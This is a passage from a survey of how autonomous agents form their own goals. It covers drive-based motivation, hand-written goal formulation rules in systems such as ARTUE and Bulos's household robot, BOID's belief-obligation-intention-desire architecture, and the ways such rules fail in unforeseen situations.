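| Recharge | 4 | Yes | Yes |
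| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |

The average utility per goal is 9 at home and 11 on the island, so an agent that chose at random and always succeeded would average 63 points after seven goals at home and 77 on the island. The motivated agent could therefore have won without any help from its motivation system. A fairer test would give both agents the same six goals in the same place.

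The utilities were random. Addison generated the numbers for each goal once and reused them, so cooking is worth almost three times as much as exploring only by chance. Cooking also happens to suit Alfred. A rough way to check this, though not Addison's own formula, is to multiply each of Alfred's ten value scores by the goal's score for the same value and add the results. Cooking gets 3.1, cleaning 1.9, and every other goal less than 1. An agent that followed these values would therefore be drawn to cooking, the goal with the highest utility. If the random numbers had given cooking 6 points and exploring 17, the same agent might have looked much worse.

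Addison acknowledges that the starting values could explain the result and suggests repeating the experiment with many random sets. That would account for chance, but the baseline would still need access to the same goals. In 2025 Addison published a journal version, with public code, that again used randomly generated goal values. Addison again claims in its abstract that motivation leads to more useful goals, and republished the abstract through the AAAI conference in 2026.

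Zhang and colleagues' ValuePlanner uses a language model to weigh values, so its designers don't have to write a score for every combination of value and goal. However, the reasons for a choice are harder to check than a sum of scores.

### Scoring goals that nobody assigned

When a person assigns a goal, success is fairly easy to define, because the agent either achieves the goal or doesn't. But an agent that chooses its own goals could succeed every time by choosing easy ones. In a 2022 dissertation abstract, Addison gives the example of an agent with a drive to stay alive that decides to remain standing in a safe place, which is a correct but trivial goal. Addison therefore required goals to be non-trivial, relevant and achievable, and behaviour to be believable for an agent with that identity.

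La VIDA tries to select goals that have high utility and fit the agent's identity. Utility scores are meant to exclude trivial goals, but they also make it harder to show a benefit from considering identity. If two agents choose from the same goals and have equal chances of success, one that considers only utility should score at least as well as one that sometimes gives up utility for a better fit. Considering identity can therefore improve the score only if it makes the agent more likely to succeed or helps it plan further ahead.

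Addison made the testable prediction that goals that suit the agent would fail less often. The 2024 paper reports that frustration, the share of subgoals that failed, peaked at the second goal and then generally fell until a slight rise at the seventh. But the baseline has no frustration score for comparison. Alfred's accumulated well-being also rose, which is weaker evidence because the well-being formula rewards goals that fit the profile, and the system selects goals partly for that fit.

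Liu and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem in an agent that plans continually to maximise its long-term rewards. When they set to zero most of the rewards that did not lead to a particular goal, the agent missed opportunities and its net utility fell sharply. This usefully demonstrates the harm of pursuing one goal too narrowly. But the score included rewards that the narrower agent had no reason to seek, so the size of the loss depends on how many such rewards the designer put in the world.

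When the same designer writes both the drives and the score, an experiment can show that the program works, that changing a weight changes behaviour in the intended direction, or that two drives interact in a way the designer didn't foresee. But it can't show that the goals are useful to anyone else, because the score reflects the designer's own opinion of which goals are useful.

Morignot and Hayes-Roth's plan to use criteria from the environment would help. For example, somebody other than the designer could choose unfamiliar buildings and measure how often a robot ran out of power, how many requests it completed and how much damage it prevented. They could then compare the robot with versions that chose goals at random or always chose the goal with the highest expected utility. People would still have to decide how to weigh a prevented leak against a late delivery, but they could do so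 before seeing which goals the robot chose.

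## Hand-written rules that turn situations into goals

A drive must track some quantity, such as battery charge or the time since the last panorama. Many situations that call for a new goal involve no such quantity. For example, a captain who sees lightning may head for shelter even though no need was building up beforehand. Designers can handle these cases with a goal formulation rule, which has the agent create a specific goal with a set priority when certain conditions hold.

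Wilensky's themes and the nannies' reports in Beaudoin and Sloman's nursery already worked much like this. Later designers put the rules in a component separate from the planner.

### The parts of a rule

An agent in command of a naval ship might have this rule: if x is a vessel, x is friendly and x is sinking, create the goal "x rescued" with priority 4. Here x is a variable that can stand for any object the agent knows about. To use the rule, the agent looks for objects that make all three conditions true. Suppose it knows of a friendly vessel, ship2, that is sinking, an enemy vessel, ship3, that is sinking, and a friendly vessel, ship4, that is not sinking. Only ship2 meets all the conditions, so the agent binds x to ship2 and creates the goal "ship2 rescued". If ship4 later starts to sink, the same rule will produce "ship4 rescued".

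A rule is a triple (C, g, i), where C is a set of conditions, g is a goal with variables and i is a priority. Let K be the set of facts the agent has observed or believes. For each substitution σ of objects for variables for which every condition in Cσ is in K, the agent creates the candidate goal gσ with priority i. One rule can therefore produce zero, one or many goals.

Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, points out that nobody can list the right goal for every situation in a rich environment. An agent with such a list would only have to look up its goals, as Aha notes, and its designer could do without rules. Even 40 yes-or-no facts allow more than a trillion situations. A rule that tests three of those facts applies whatever the other 37 are, so it covers about 137 billion situations at once.

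Rules can be this short because most facts about a situation are irrelevant to any given goal. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) used 40 to 70 facts to describe each naval situation, including the position and speed of every vessel. Typically, one to five of these facts were enough to identify when a goal applied.

### Bulos's household robot

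Remedios de Dios Bulos, at the University of Sussex, presented goal formulation as a separate research issue for AI in 1994. Bulos used the term broadly, to include checking whether goals are feasible, ranking them and revising them. The step that involves rules is goal detection, Bulos's term for producing candidate goals.

By 1996 Bulos had programmed a simulated household robot in the logic programming language Prolog. Some entries in the program linked a stimulus to a desire and a motive. For instance, rain threatens the house, which the robot has a motive to protect, so it triggers the desire to keep the rain out. Other entries linked each desire to states the robot could bring about directly, such as a closed window.

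The robot could apply its entries to forecasts as well as to present facts. It expected a strong wind that afternoon, so it also formed the goal of closing the window. If it lacked a fact that one of its desires depended on, it formed the goal of finding out. For example, it didn't know whether there was a threat outside, so it decided to look.

In a test run, the robot formed one goal to close the window to keep out the rain and another to open it to improve the air. Each goal followed correctly from its own entry, but the goals conflicted because the entries applied independently of one another. Bulos left the choice between such goals to a later stage of processing.

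### ARTUE's principles

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents a fuller system of this kind, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). As ARTUE carries out a plan, it compares its observations with the results expected from the plan. If they differ, it looks for hidden facts that would explain the difference. It then applies its goal formulation rules, called principles, to the situation and the explanation.

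Experts write the principles by hand. Each one specifies a set of conditions, the goal ARTUE should form when they hold, and how important that goal is relative to others. The conditions can refer to both observed facts and beliefs that ARTUE has inferred.

A goal's importance is a number called its intensity, which is used to rank goals. The expert fixes this number in advance, so unlike the intensity of Norman's alarms, it doesn't change with time. The goal of sheltering from a storm has the same intensity whether the storm is hours away or almost overhead, unless the expert has written separate principles for the two cases.

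A new goal joins a set of pending goals, which may include the one ARTUE was given at the start. A component called the goal manager can delete or change goals in this set, and it selects the one to send to the planner. The planner, SHOP2, breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Each goal needs a corresponding task, so an expert who writes a principle for rescuing ships must make sure SHOP2 has a task for rescuing them. This requirement reduces the risk of MADbot's problem, in which a drive could create a goal that the planner had no way to achieve.

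### A storm on the way to port

In one of ARTUE's test scenarios, a cargo ship meets a storm. Powell and colleagues give a rule that suits this event: if there are signs of a storm, select the goal "ship1 sheltered". The intensities below are illustrative.

ARTUE starts with the goal of delivering the cargo, at intensity 2. Its plan gives the ship's expected position after each leg of the voyage and includes no lightning. When lightning strikes a nearby iceberg, ARTUE subtracts the facts it expected from the facts it observes, which leaves the lightning. An approaching storm would explain it, so ARTUE adds the storm to its beliefs.

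The belief satisfies the condition of the shelter rule, which creates the goal "ship1 sheltered" with an intensity of 6. The goal manager selects the stronger of the two pending goals, and SHOP2 plans a route to shelter. The delivery goal stays pending, so the ship can return to it after the storm.

The new goal is the agent's own by the test in the first section. If headquarters cancelled the delivery during the storm, the ship would no longer need to reach port but would still need shelter. The expert wrote the rule, but nobody assigned the goal on this occasion, and the agent did not derive it from its plan for the delivery.

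Suppose another vessel then begins to sink, and a principle creates the goal of rescuing it with an intensity of 4. The ship will stay in shelter while the other vessel goes down. If the expert had chosen 8, the ship would go out into the storm. The expert has to choose the number without knowing how violent the storm will be or how far away the vessel will sink.

Most differences between prediction and observation should not produce a goal. According to a survey by Vattam, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha in the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning* (edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), ARTUE treats a numerical value as unexpected if it differs from the prediction by more than 0.1 per cent of the observed value. A ship observed at 20.1 knots when the plan predicted 20 would count. ARTUE therefore detects many trivial differences and depends on its principles to separate them from the few events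 that matter. If no principle applies, it can carry on or make a new plan for its current goal.

### What a rule can do that a drive cannot

MADbot's battery trigger amounts to a very simple rule with one numerical condition. Rules become more useful when their conditions contain objects and beliefs.

Unlike MADbot's drives, a rule with a variable can produce a goal about an object that the designer didn't know about. The survey's example is a search and rescue robot that enters a building without knowing how many rooms it has. A rule that creates a goal to search each newly found room gives the robot one goal per room. Dora, a mobile robot that Marc Hanheide, Nick Hawes and others described in 2010, formed a goal to explore each new room it detected. Other researchers added information about how to look for objects, because a robot that has to find an unknown number of victims can't wait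 for them to appear.

A rule can also respond to the cause of an event when the sensors show only its effects. Suppose a ship explodes nearby. The survey notes that either a gas leak or a torpedo could explain the explosion. If the agent infers a torpedo, one rule can create the goal of finding the submarine that fired it. If the agent infers a leak, another rule can create the goal of helping the crew. A drive that tracked only the damage would have the same value in both cases. The rules have this advantage only when the agent infers the right cause. An agent that mistakes a gas leak for a torpedo will search for a submarine that isn't there.

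People can read a rule and often spot its mistakes. Powell and colleagues, whose agent learned when to form goals instead of being given principles, imagine it deciding to shelter because there were signs of a storm and a helicopter was at a particular position. A sailor can see at once that the helicopter is irrelevant. Mistakes are harder to find in a system like Clarion, which chooses a goal by summing drive strengths and relevance scores, because an observer may struggle to tell which number was wrong. Checking rules one at a time has limits, though, as Bulos's robot showed with the window.

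This precision requires somebody to write new principles for each environment. A later section covers situations that the principles don't anticipate. A variant called M-ARTUE replaced the principles with drives that didn't depend on knowledge of a particular environment and left the rest of ARTUE unchanged. The designers of such an agent no longer have to list the situations that call for a goal, but they also can no longer specify that a ship should take shelter when there is lightning.

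### How ARTUE did in the Navy simulation

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator from the University of Southern California that Navy officers use for training. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues had adapted it for research on agents (*Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, 2009). The player gives orders to ships, planes and helicopters but sees only part of what is happening. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises the three scenarios.

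| Scenario | Starting goal | Complication | Further goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A submarine attacks | Identify the submarine and destroy it |
| Iceberg | Carry cargo between points | Lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises | Take shelter, and rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Sweep the mines |

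In an ablation for the 2010 evaluation, Molineaux and colleagues found that every component of ARTUE, including its goal reasoning, contributed to its good performance.

ARTUE was compared with two simpler agents. PLAN1 makes one plan for its original goal and keeps to it. REPLAN makes a new plan when something goes wrong, but always for the same goal. Comparing ARTUE with REPLAN is more informative, because it separates the benefit of forming new goals from the benefit of revising plans. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, also tested ARTUE in a second simulation, based on a strategy game, where it again did better than agents that planned once or replanned for the initial goal.

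These results show that the principles, taken together, worked with the rest of the system. They are weaker evidence that an agent needs to form goals, for the same reason as Liu and colleagues' result in the previous section. In Scouting, the agent earns a reward for destroying the submarine, and an agent limited to identifying ships has no reason to seek that reward.

McKenney and Ruml raised a different objection. They wrote that taking the carburettor out of an engine will stop it, but this doesn't prove that engines need carburettors, since fuel injection might work better. In their view, a good enough planner could replace the principles, the intensities and the goal manager.

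### A planner without goal rules

McKenney and Ruml gave their agent a single goal, to keep penalties low. Its ship had to protect cargo ships from submarines that it could detect only in adjacent squares of a grid. The penalty was 1 for each move, 10 for damage to the agent's own ship, 40 for losing it, 20 for damage to a cargo ship and 80 for losing one.

The agent used a method called hindsight optimization. Before each move, it imagined 30 worlds that fitted what it had seen so far, with submarines in different places. For every move it could make, it searched for the cheapest course of action over the next five steps in each imagined world, and averaged the results:

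Q(a) = average over the imagined worlds of [cost of a + cheapest cost of the steps that follow]

It then made the move with the lowest average. McKenney and Ruml ran it on 200 random maps of 7 by 7 squares, each with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. It had lower costs than two other ships. One, their counterpart to PLAN1, patrolled a fixed rectangle. The other, their counterpart to REPLAN, also moved to protect cargo ships under attack. Only a version that could see every submarine did better.

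The agent patrolled without a rule telling it to. In another run, it initially believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the penalty for moving. When submarines attacked both cargo ships at once, it changed its beliefs and behaviour. ARTUE would have needed a principle to make this change.

This shows that some behaviour that looks like goal formulation can come from planning alone. But no agent with principles like ARTUE's was tested, so it doesn't show that planning works better than rules. The grid was small, and the world didn't change while the agent planned. With up to five possible moves and 30 imagined worlds, the agent might run 150 searches before each step. Matching a few conditions takes far less computation, which matters on a ship that has seconds to react to a torpedo.

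The planner also depends on the designer's judgement. An expert who writes principles decides that rescuing a ship is worth an intensity of 4, while McKenney and Ruml decided that losing a cargo ship was twice as bad as losing the agent's own ship. But given these costs, the planner can estimate whether an attempt to save a cargo ship is likely to succeed and what else it would put at risk, whereas a fixed intensity stays the same even if the rescue is hopeless.

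The patrols are means to the one standing goal of keeping costs low, much like the recharges in Coddington's alternative design for the rover. By the first section's test, then, they are not parentless goals. McKenney and Ruml accept that one could still call the planner's choices goal reasoning.

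## Deriving goals from desires, obligations and intentions

One of ARTUE's rules can send a ship to shelter from a storm, but the rule doesn't record whether the captain wants to shelter, has orders to shelter or has already decided to. An agent could use these differences to choose between rules that call for incompatible goals, for example by putting promises before wishes, without needing a priority number for each rule. Around 2001, Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, Leendert van der Torre and others in Amsterdam designed an architecture called BOID on this principle. They sorted an agent's rules into beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the order in which the agent applies the four sets affects which goals it forms.

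### The gap in belief-desire-intention agents

BOID extends belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a large family of designs based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. Bratman argued that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. An agent normally sticks to its intentions, which makes its behaviour more stable. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent updates its beliefs, generates a set of desires, and filters them to get its intentions. The intentions must be consistent, although the desires may contradict one another.

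Many designs did little to support the second step. According to *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), the agent typically defines its desires and intentions in advance, and the system checks only afterwards whether they are consistent. Wassel and Thomason found a similar gap in a 1989 procedural reasoning system inspired by BDI designs. It could create subgoals, but apparently no goals without a parent goal.

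### Default rules and extensions

Each of BOID's four components is a set of conditional rules. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) treats obligations as external motives and desires as internal ones. Intentions are the results of earlier decisions. A later section discusses whether an obligation is a good reason to adopt a goal.

The rules work as in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for rules that have exceptions. The agent keeps a set of conclusions, E, which at first contains only its observations. It can apply a default rule a → w when E contains a and does not contain ¬w ("not w"). It then adds w and its logical consequences to E, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. The final set is called an extension.

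Two default rules can lead to opposite conclusions. In an example that Broersen and colleagues took from the logician Richmond Thomason, someone has a reason to believe the porch light is off, because they asked their daughter to turn it off. They also have a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when they last saw it. Whichever rule they apply first blocks the other, so there are two consistent extensions, one with the light on and one with it off.

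BOID sets the priority of its rules with a function ρ, which gives every rule a number. The agent uses the applicable rule with the lowest number. In the simplest version, all the rules in one component come before all the rules in the next, so the order of the components defines a type of agent. A social agent puts obligations before desires, a selfish agent does the reverse, and a stable agent puts its existing intentions before both.

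Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues considered only the six that put beliefs first. Suppose an agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off work and can't take a vacation without time off. If it applies its beliefs first, it concludes that it won't take a vacation, which blocks the desire. If it applies the desire first, it concludes that it will take one despite having no time off, which Broersen and colleagues call wishful thinking.

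### A social and a selfish agent plan the same trip

Broersen and colleagues' most complex example has an agent that intends to go to a conference. It should not spend too much on the trip, so it can have an expensive flight or a better hotel, but not both. It would like the better hotel. However, the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. Following their description of the case, the rules are:

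| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 1 | (always) | The flight is expensive |
| Belief 2 | The trip doesn't cost too much | Cheap flight and better hotel |
| Belief 3 | The trip doesn't cost too much | Expensive flight and budget hotel |
| Intention | (always) | Go to the conference |
| Obligation | The agent goes to the conference | The trip doesn't cost too much |
| Desire | (always) | Better hotel |

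Both agents in the example are stable, so they start by applying belief 1, which adds the expensive flight, and then the intention, which adds the conference.

The social agent turns next to its obligation. It is going to the conference, so it concludes that the trip must not cost too much. After each successful rule, a BOID agent goes back to its beliefs to work out the consequences. Belief 2 is blocked because the flight is expensive, but belief 3 applies and adds the budget hotel. The agent considers its desire for a better hotel last, and the budget hotel blocks it. The agent therefore goes to the conference and books a budget hotel.

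The selfish agent applies its desire before its obligation, and it adds the better hotel because nothing yet contradicts it. Broersen and colleagues give its final extension as the expensive flight, the conference and the better hotel. The two agents have the same six rules and form different goals only because they apply them in different orders.

The selfish agent's result needs one more belief, though, namely that an expensive flight and a better hotel together cost too much. Without it, the obligation is still applicable by the published definition after the agent has chosen the better hotel, because nothing in the extension contradicts it. The agent would therefore also conclude that the trip doesn't cost too much. Beliefs 2 and 3 are then both blocked, so the mistake goes unnoticed. BOID can resolve a conflict only if the designer has written the beliefs needed to detect it.

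The goal of keeping the cost down is also an awkward case for the test in the first section. By that test it looks like a subgoal, because it would make no sense if the agent dropped the conference. But the obligation limits how the agent may pursue a goal it already has, and saving money is not a step towards attending.

### Choosing between whole extensions

Broersen and colleagues argued that an agent can't resolve every conflict as soon as it meets one, using an example from Dignum and others. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and can't do both. He also has a duty to tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. Even if the task is trivial, Al will look unreliable if he drops it without telling Bob. But the duty to tell Bob applies only once Al has decided not to do the task, so he overlooks it if he compares only the two promises.

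In the full version of BOID, several rules can share the same priority. The agent follows each possible choice to its end, which produces several extensions, and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues suggested a few ways to select, such as picking at random or preferring the extension that satisfies the most desires, but conceded that all have drawbacks.

The agent passes the selected extension to a planner. If the planner can't turn it into a feasible plan, the agent sends the next best extension, a fallback that MADbot's drives didn't provide.

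Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in Prolog so that people could try different types of agent on the examples. The prototype shows that the rules can run on a computer. They didn't test whether social or selfish agents do better at anything.

### Wishful thinking and the missing clock

Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, turned the ban on wishful thinking into a property one can check for any agent of this kind. If we remove some or all of the desires that contributed to an extension E, the agent must have an extension in which every belief rule it applies is one it also applied in E. In other words, adding a desire must not make the agent give up a belief it would otherwise have held.

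Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that rain will make it wet, but wants to stay dry. From these beliefs alone, it concludes that it will get wet. It must therefore reach the same conclusion when the desire is added, so staying dry can't become a goal.

An agent that puts beliefs first can still engage in some kinds of wishful thinking. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, discuss an agent that wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if some is available. If the designer writes this belief as the default rule "have decaf → decaf is available", the agent applies its desire and then concludes that decaf is available. No belief contradicts the desire, so giving beliefs priority doesn't block this conclusion. In their revised architecture, the agent instead forms a conditional intention to have decaf if there is some.

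A more basic problem is that the rules don't specify times. The 2005 paper gives the example of an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. The belief is about the fence now and the desire is about the fence later, so the agent could simply paint it. But the notation can't express this difference. The example therefore has the same form as the case of the rain, and the belief should override the desire here too. Broersen and colleagues set such cases aside and assumed that every conflict in their examples was real.

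This affects ordinary goals, because a goal usually describes something that isn't true yet. A household robot that believes its battery isn't full and wants it to be full would drop the desire and never recharge. The designer can avoid this by treating "full now" and "full by noon" as unrelated statements, but must then write the connection between them by hand.

### Wassel and Thomason's forgotten toothpaste

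Wassel and Thomason avoid this problem by using the situation calculus, a logic in which each fact belongs to a particular situation. Their recharging rule refers to the charge in the present situation and the charge in a later one. These are different facts, so a low charge now doesn't conflict with the desire for a higher charge soon.

They divide the path from desire to intention into three steps. Desires and opportunities produce provisional goals, planning finds ways to achieve them, and evaluating the plans determines which become intentions. They say the first step has been neglected. Coddington's drives created goals, but a threshold on a quantity can't express a conditional desire such as "if I'm going to miss my class, someone else needs to teach it".

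Wassel and Thomason wrote that they knew of no attempt to specify in logic the reasoning behind goal generation. BOID was such an attempt, and its designers had adapted one of its ideas, selecting an extension, from a logic that Thomason published in 2000. Wassel and Thomason's own contribution is to show how an agent can derive new desires from the ones it already has.

In their example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds that there is no toothpaste. Later, on the way to an appointment, the traveller passes a drugstore and decides to buy some. The logic accounts for this in stages:

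1. The traveller has a standing desire, in the form of a default rule, to brush their teeth at bedtime.
2. Brushing requires toothpaste. A "metarule", which derives one default from another, says that if doing something is desirable and requires a resource, having the resource is also desirable, with the same priority.
3. Noticing that the toothpaste is missing turns this derived desire into a provisional goal, and the traveller starts to plan.
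4. The plan fails because the traveller doesn't know where a drugstore is and has no time to find out. This produces a new desire, to know where one is.
5. Seeing the drugstore satisfies the new desire and reactivates the plan.

The new desire stays linked to the original one, so it disappears if the traveller no longer needs to brush. Norman's agent also watched for opportunities to achieve goals it had put off. Here the failed plan determines what to watch for, so the designer would not have to list the opportunities.

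Wassel and Thomason argue that ordinary subgoaling cannot explain the purchase, because a BDI agent must complete a plan before it adopts an intention, and this plan was incomplete. Their account differs little from subgoaling, as they nearly admit, because the traveller still wants to find a drugstore only to get toothpaste. It also depends on the traveller noticing at the right moment that the toothpaste is missing from the luggage. They leave this noticing to memory and attention, which they suspect are not suitable for logic.

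They also point out that desires rarely contradict each other directly. A computer scientist who wants to speak at a conference and attend a family reunion has a conflict only because both are on the same dates, and she may not discover this until she tries to plan. They therefore propose combining extensions with plans. A plan extension contains a plan that achieves all the desires in it, and two desires are "practically incompatible" if no plan extension satisfies both. They sketch this proposal but do not work it out formally.

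### What a priority order leaves out

Many of these conflicts call for a compromise, which default rules don't provide. Wassel and Thomason imagine a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as they want to keep to their diet. The rules produce two extensions, one with the cheesecake and one with the diet. A low-calorie dessert might be the sensible choice, but it appears in neither, because the dieter has no desire for it. Clarion's combined score could favour the low-calorie dessert, but somebody would still have to supply it as a candidate.

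The order also doesn't represent how strong a desire or obligation is. If every obligation comes before every desire, a social agent will put a trivial duty ahead of something it badly wants. A designer can avoid this by ranking individual rules, but must then make many more decisions by hand. Wassel and Thomason's recharging rule needs a priority that changes with the charge, but they offered no mechanism for updating priorities and didn't expect one to be easy to build. They also doubted that emotional strength, the value of outcomes and risk could all be combined in a single order.

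Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, instead let an agent hold its beliefs, desires and intentions to different degrees. The degree of an intention reflects the benefit of the goal and the cost of achieving it. Their logic is sound and complete, which means that its rules prove all the conclusions that follow from the agent's attitudes and no others. Pereira and Tettamanzi worked on algorithms that would let an agent generate graded goals efficiently. The degrees still need a source, and proving that the agent reasons correctly from them doesn't show that they are right.

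*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes N-Jason, an agent language from 2014 that considers deadlines and priorities when scheduling plans for obligations. This helps an agent meet its existing obligations on time.

Pandžić and colleagues tried to make the reasons behind a priority explicit. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child on the way. BOID gives the right answer if the designer ranks the duty to help above the duty to keep the appointment, but the ranking doesn't include the reason. In the revised architecture, obligations start from a purpose, as in "in order to save a life, help the child". The agent ranks saving lives above keeping promises, forms the intention to help, and reduces the priority of the lunch to zero. One ranking of purposes could cover many duties, but the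 designer still has to write it. Pandžić and colleagues planned to replace such priorities with rules about when one kind of motive matters more than another.

Agents can also give reasons through arguments. In *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic*, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2015) treat each chain of rules as an argument. An argument defeats another if it contradicts a step in the other argument and that step doesn't have higher priority. They proved that the conclusions of the winning arguments are exactly the extensions of prioritised default logic, which researchers had used to represent BOID agents. An agent could therefore explain its choice of hotel as a short debate that a person can follow and challenge. The equivalence also means that any flaw in the priorities carries over to the arguments. In *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and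 Normative Goals*, Modgil and Luck also let agents argue about whether a desire or a norm should win in a given case, because always enforcing norms can obstruct individual goals for no good reason.

Some recent designers use a language model instead of writing rules. In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of public opinion on social media, the model generates motivations from each simulated user's beliefs and gives each motivation one of five strengths, from very low to very high. The designers chose this approach because they thought fixed rules couldn't capture how the same news can stir one user's sense of justice and another's curiosity. They still supply a list of possible motivations for each type of user. The agents gain the measure of strength that BOID lacked, but nobody can prove in advance which motivation the model will produce.

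## How hand-written goal rules fail in unforeseen situations

The designer of an agent's goal rules has to anticipate the situations the agent will meet. On a long mission, an agent with rules like ARTUE's or BOID's will sooner or later meet a situation its designer didn't think of. The rules can fail there in several ways, some much easier for the agent to notice than others. Researchers have tried replacing the rules with general drives, and have also argued that a good enough planner needs neither rules nor drives.

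### Five ways to fail

Sometimes no rule matches the situation. Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga (in the 2013 workshop volume edited by Aha and colleagues) described a simulated driver that could follow a route and avoid obstacles but had no information about the danger of ice. When it tried to turn a corner on ice, the car lost traction. The driver made its usual correction, turning the wheel further, and crashed into a building.

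The driver could have noticed the problem, because it had predicted how the car would respond. In another run, it checked these predictions and suspended its route when its usual corrections stopped working. It then followed its standing safety goals, steering in the direction the car was moving and braking until it regained control. It missed the turn but stopped safely and planned a new route. Its designers had foreseen a loss of control and written rules for it, though none of their rules mentioned ice.

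This remedy works only if the failed prediction is reported to the part of the agent that forms goals. When the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a goal-forming agent on a real underwater vehicle, the low-level control software once misjudged the vehicle's motion. The vehicle went well off course, but the software didn't report it, so the agent had nothing to match against its rules. Even a reported difference may have no effect. Most differences ARTUE detects are trivial and match no rule, so it doesn't treat the lack of a match as a sign that something is wrong.

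A rule can also match but produce the wrong goal because its conditions leave out something important. In an example from the workshop volume, an underwater vehicle is measuring salinity near the surface when a ship enters the area and stops. If the ship is friendly, the vehicle could surface and ask it to leave, but a military vehicle in unfriendly waters should stop and stay silent. A designer who had only friendly ships in mind might write the rule "if a ship stops in the survey area, surface and ask it to leave", which would give the vehicle away in unfriendly waters. The vehicle probably wouldn't detect the mistake in time, because surfacing would go as expected.

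A rule may produce a suitable goal but give it the wrong priority. Another project in the volume uses a team of drones to trace airborne pollution to its source. Suppose a drone forms a goal to recharge when its charge falls below 30 per cent, and an expert gives this goal a priority of 4 and the goal of following a plume a priority of 6. A drone at 29 per cent can reasonably finish with the plume first, but one at 5 per cent will probably crash if it tries to do the same. No single priority for recharging suits both cases, so the expert would need another rule for very low charge. A drone could detect the problem in advance if it predicted its charge at the end of the search, but not if it only compared priorities.

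Two sensible rules can reverse each other's effects, as when Bulos's robot had one goal to open a window and another to close it. The underwater vehicle might have one rule to move away when a ship is within 500 metres, and another to return to its survey when no ship is that close. It could then retreat to 510 metres, turn back, come within 500 metres and retreat again, indefinitely. Noise in its range sensor could also make it switch back and forth.

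An agent can detect this failure quite easily if it keeps a record of its goals, because the same two goals will keep alternating without progress on either. The designer could prevent the loop by having the vehicle return only when the ship is at least 700 metres away. But any two rules might interact, and 50 rules make 1,225 pairs to check.

Finally, the agent may infer the wrong cause for what it observes. Bobrow and colleagues point out that when a car's brakes have no effect, the car may be on ice or the brakes may be broken. A driver that wrongly concludes the brakes are broken might form the goal of getting them repaired. It could discover the mistake later, when the brakes work again on a dry road.

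Even an agent that always infers the most likely cause can form the wrong goal. In the survey's example of an exploding ship, the cause could be a gas leak or a torpedo, and a leak is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 ship in 100 has a leak, which causes an explosion half the time, and 1 in 1,000 is hit by a torpedo, which causes an explosion 90 per cent of the time. If there are no other causes, the probability that a torpedo caused a given explosion is 0.0009/(0.005 + 0.0009), or about 15 per cent. An agent that believes only the more likely explanation will help the crew without looking for a submarine, although a 15 per cent chance that a submarine attacked, and could attack again, is worth investigating.

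### General drives in place of rules

Wilson, Molineaux and Aha (2013), in *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation*, tried to avoid having to list situations in advance. Their agent, M-ARTUE ("Motivated ARTUE"), replaces ARTUE's principles with three "motivators", which score possible goals. The paper uses the word much more narrowly than Sloman does, since M-ARTUE's motivators are all drives.

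Each motivator has an urgency function, which measures how much the agent currently needs to satisfy the motivator, and a fitness function, which measures how well a plan would satisfy it.

| Motivator | What makes it urgent | Which plans have high fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Time passes without the agent achieving any of its operators' goals | Plans that achieve an operator's goal |
| Opportunity | The agent has used up resources or has few actions available | Plans that preserve resources and keep many actions available |
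| Exploration | The mission has only just begun; urgency then falls with time | Plans that visit many new states |

To score a goal g, M-ARTUE needs a plan for achieving it. Let X be the sequence of states the agent expects to pass through as it carries out that plan, and let s be its current state. The score is:

F(g) = Σ urgency(m, s) × fitness(m, X)

The sum runs over the three motivators m, and the agent prefers the goal with the highest score. Clarion also adds the support from several drives, but M-ARTUE bases its scores on the expected course of a plan. The same goal can therefore score well if the agent has an easy route to it and badly if the only route uses most of its power.

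Suppose a rover can drive to a destination set by its operators, recharge, or visit a ridge it hasn't seen. Early in the mission, the urgencies are 0.2 for social, 0.3 for opportunity and 0.9 for exploration. Later, social rises to 0.9 and opportunity to 0.5, while exploration falls to 0.2.

| Goal | Social fitness | Opportunity fitness | Exploration fitness | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
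| Reach the destination | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.56 | **1.11** |
| Recharge | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Visit the ridge | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.93** | 0.38 |

The rover explores first and then turns to its assigned task, although nobody wrote a rule for when to switch. The motivators don't refer to ridges or rovers. They use the planner's existing model of the world to determine which resources the agent has and which actions it can take. A designer moving the agent to a new environment would have to write a new planning model, as with any planner, but no new goal rules.

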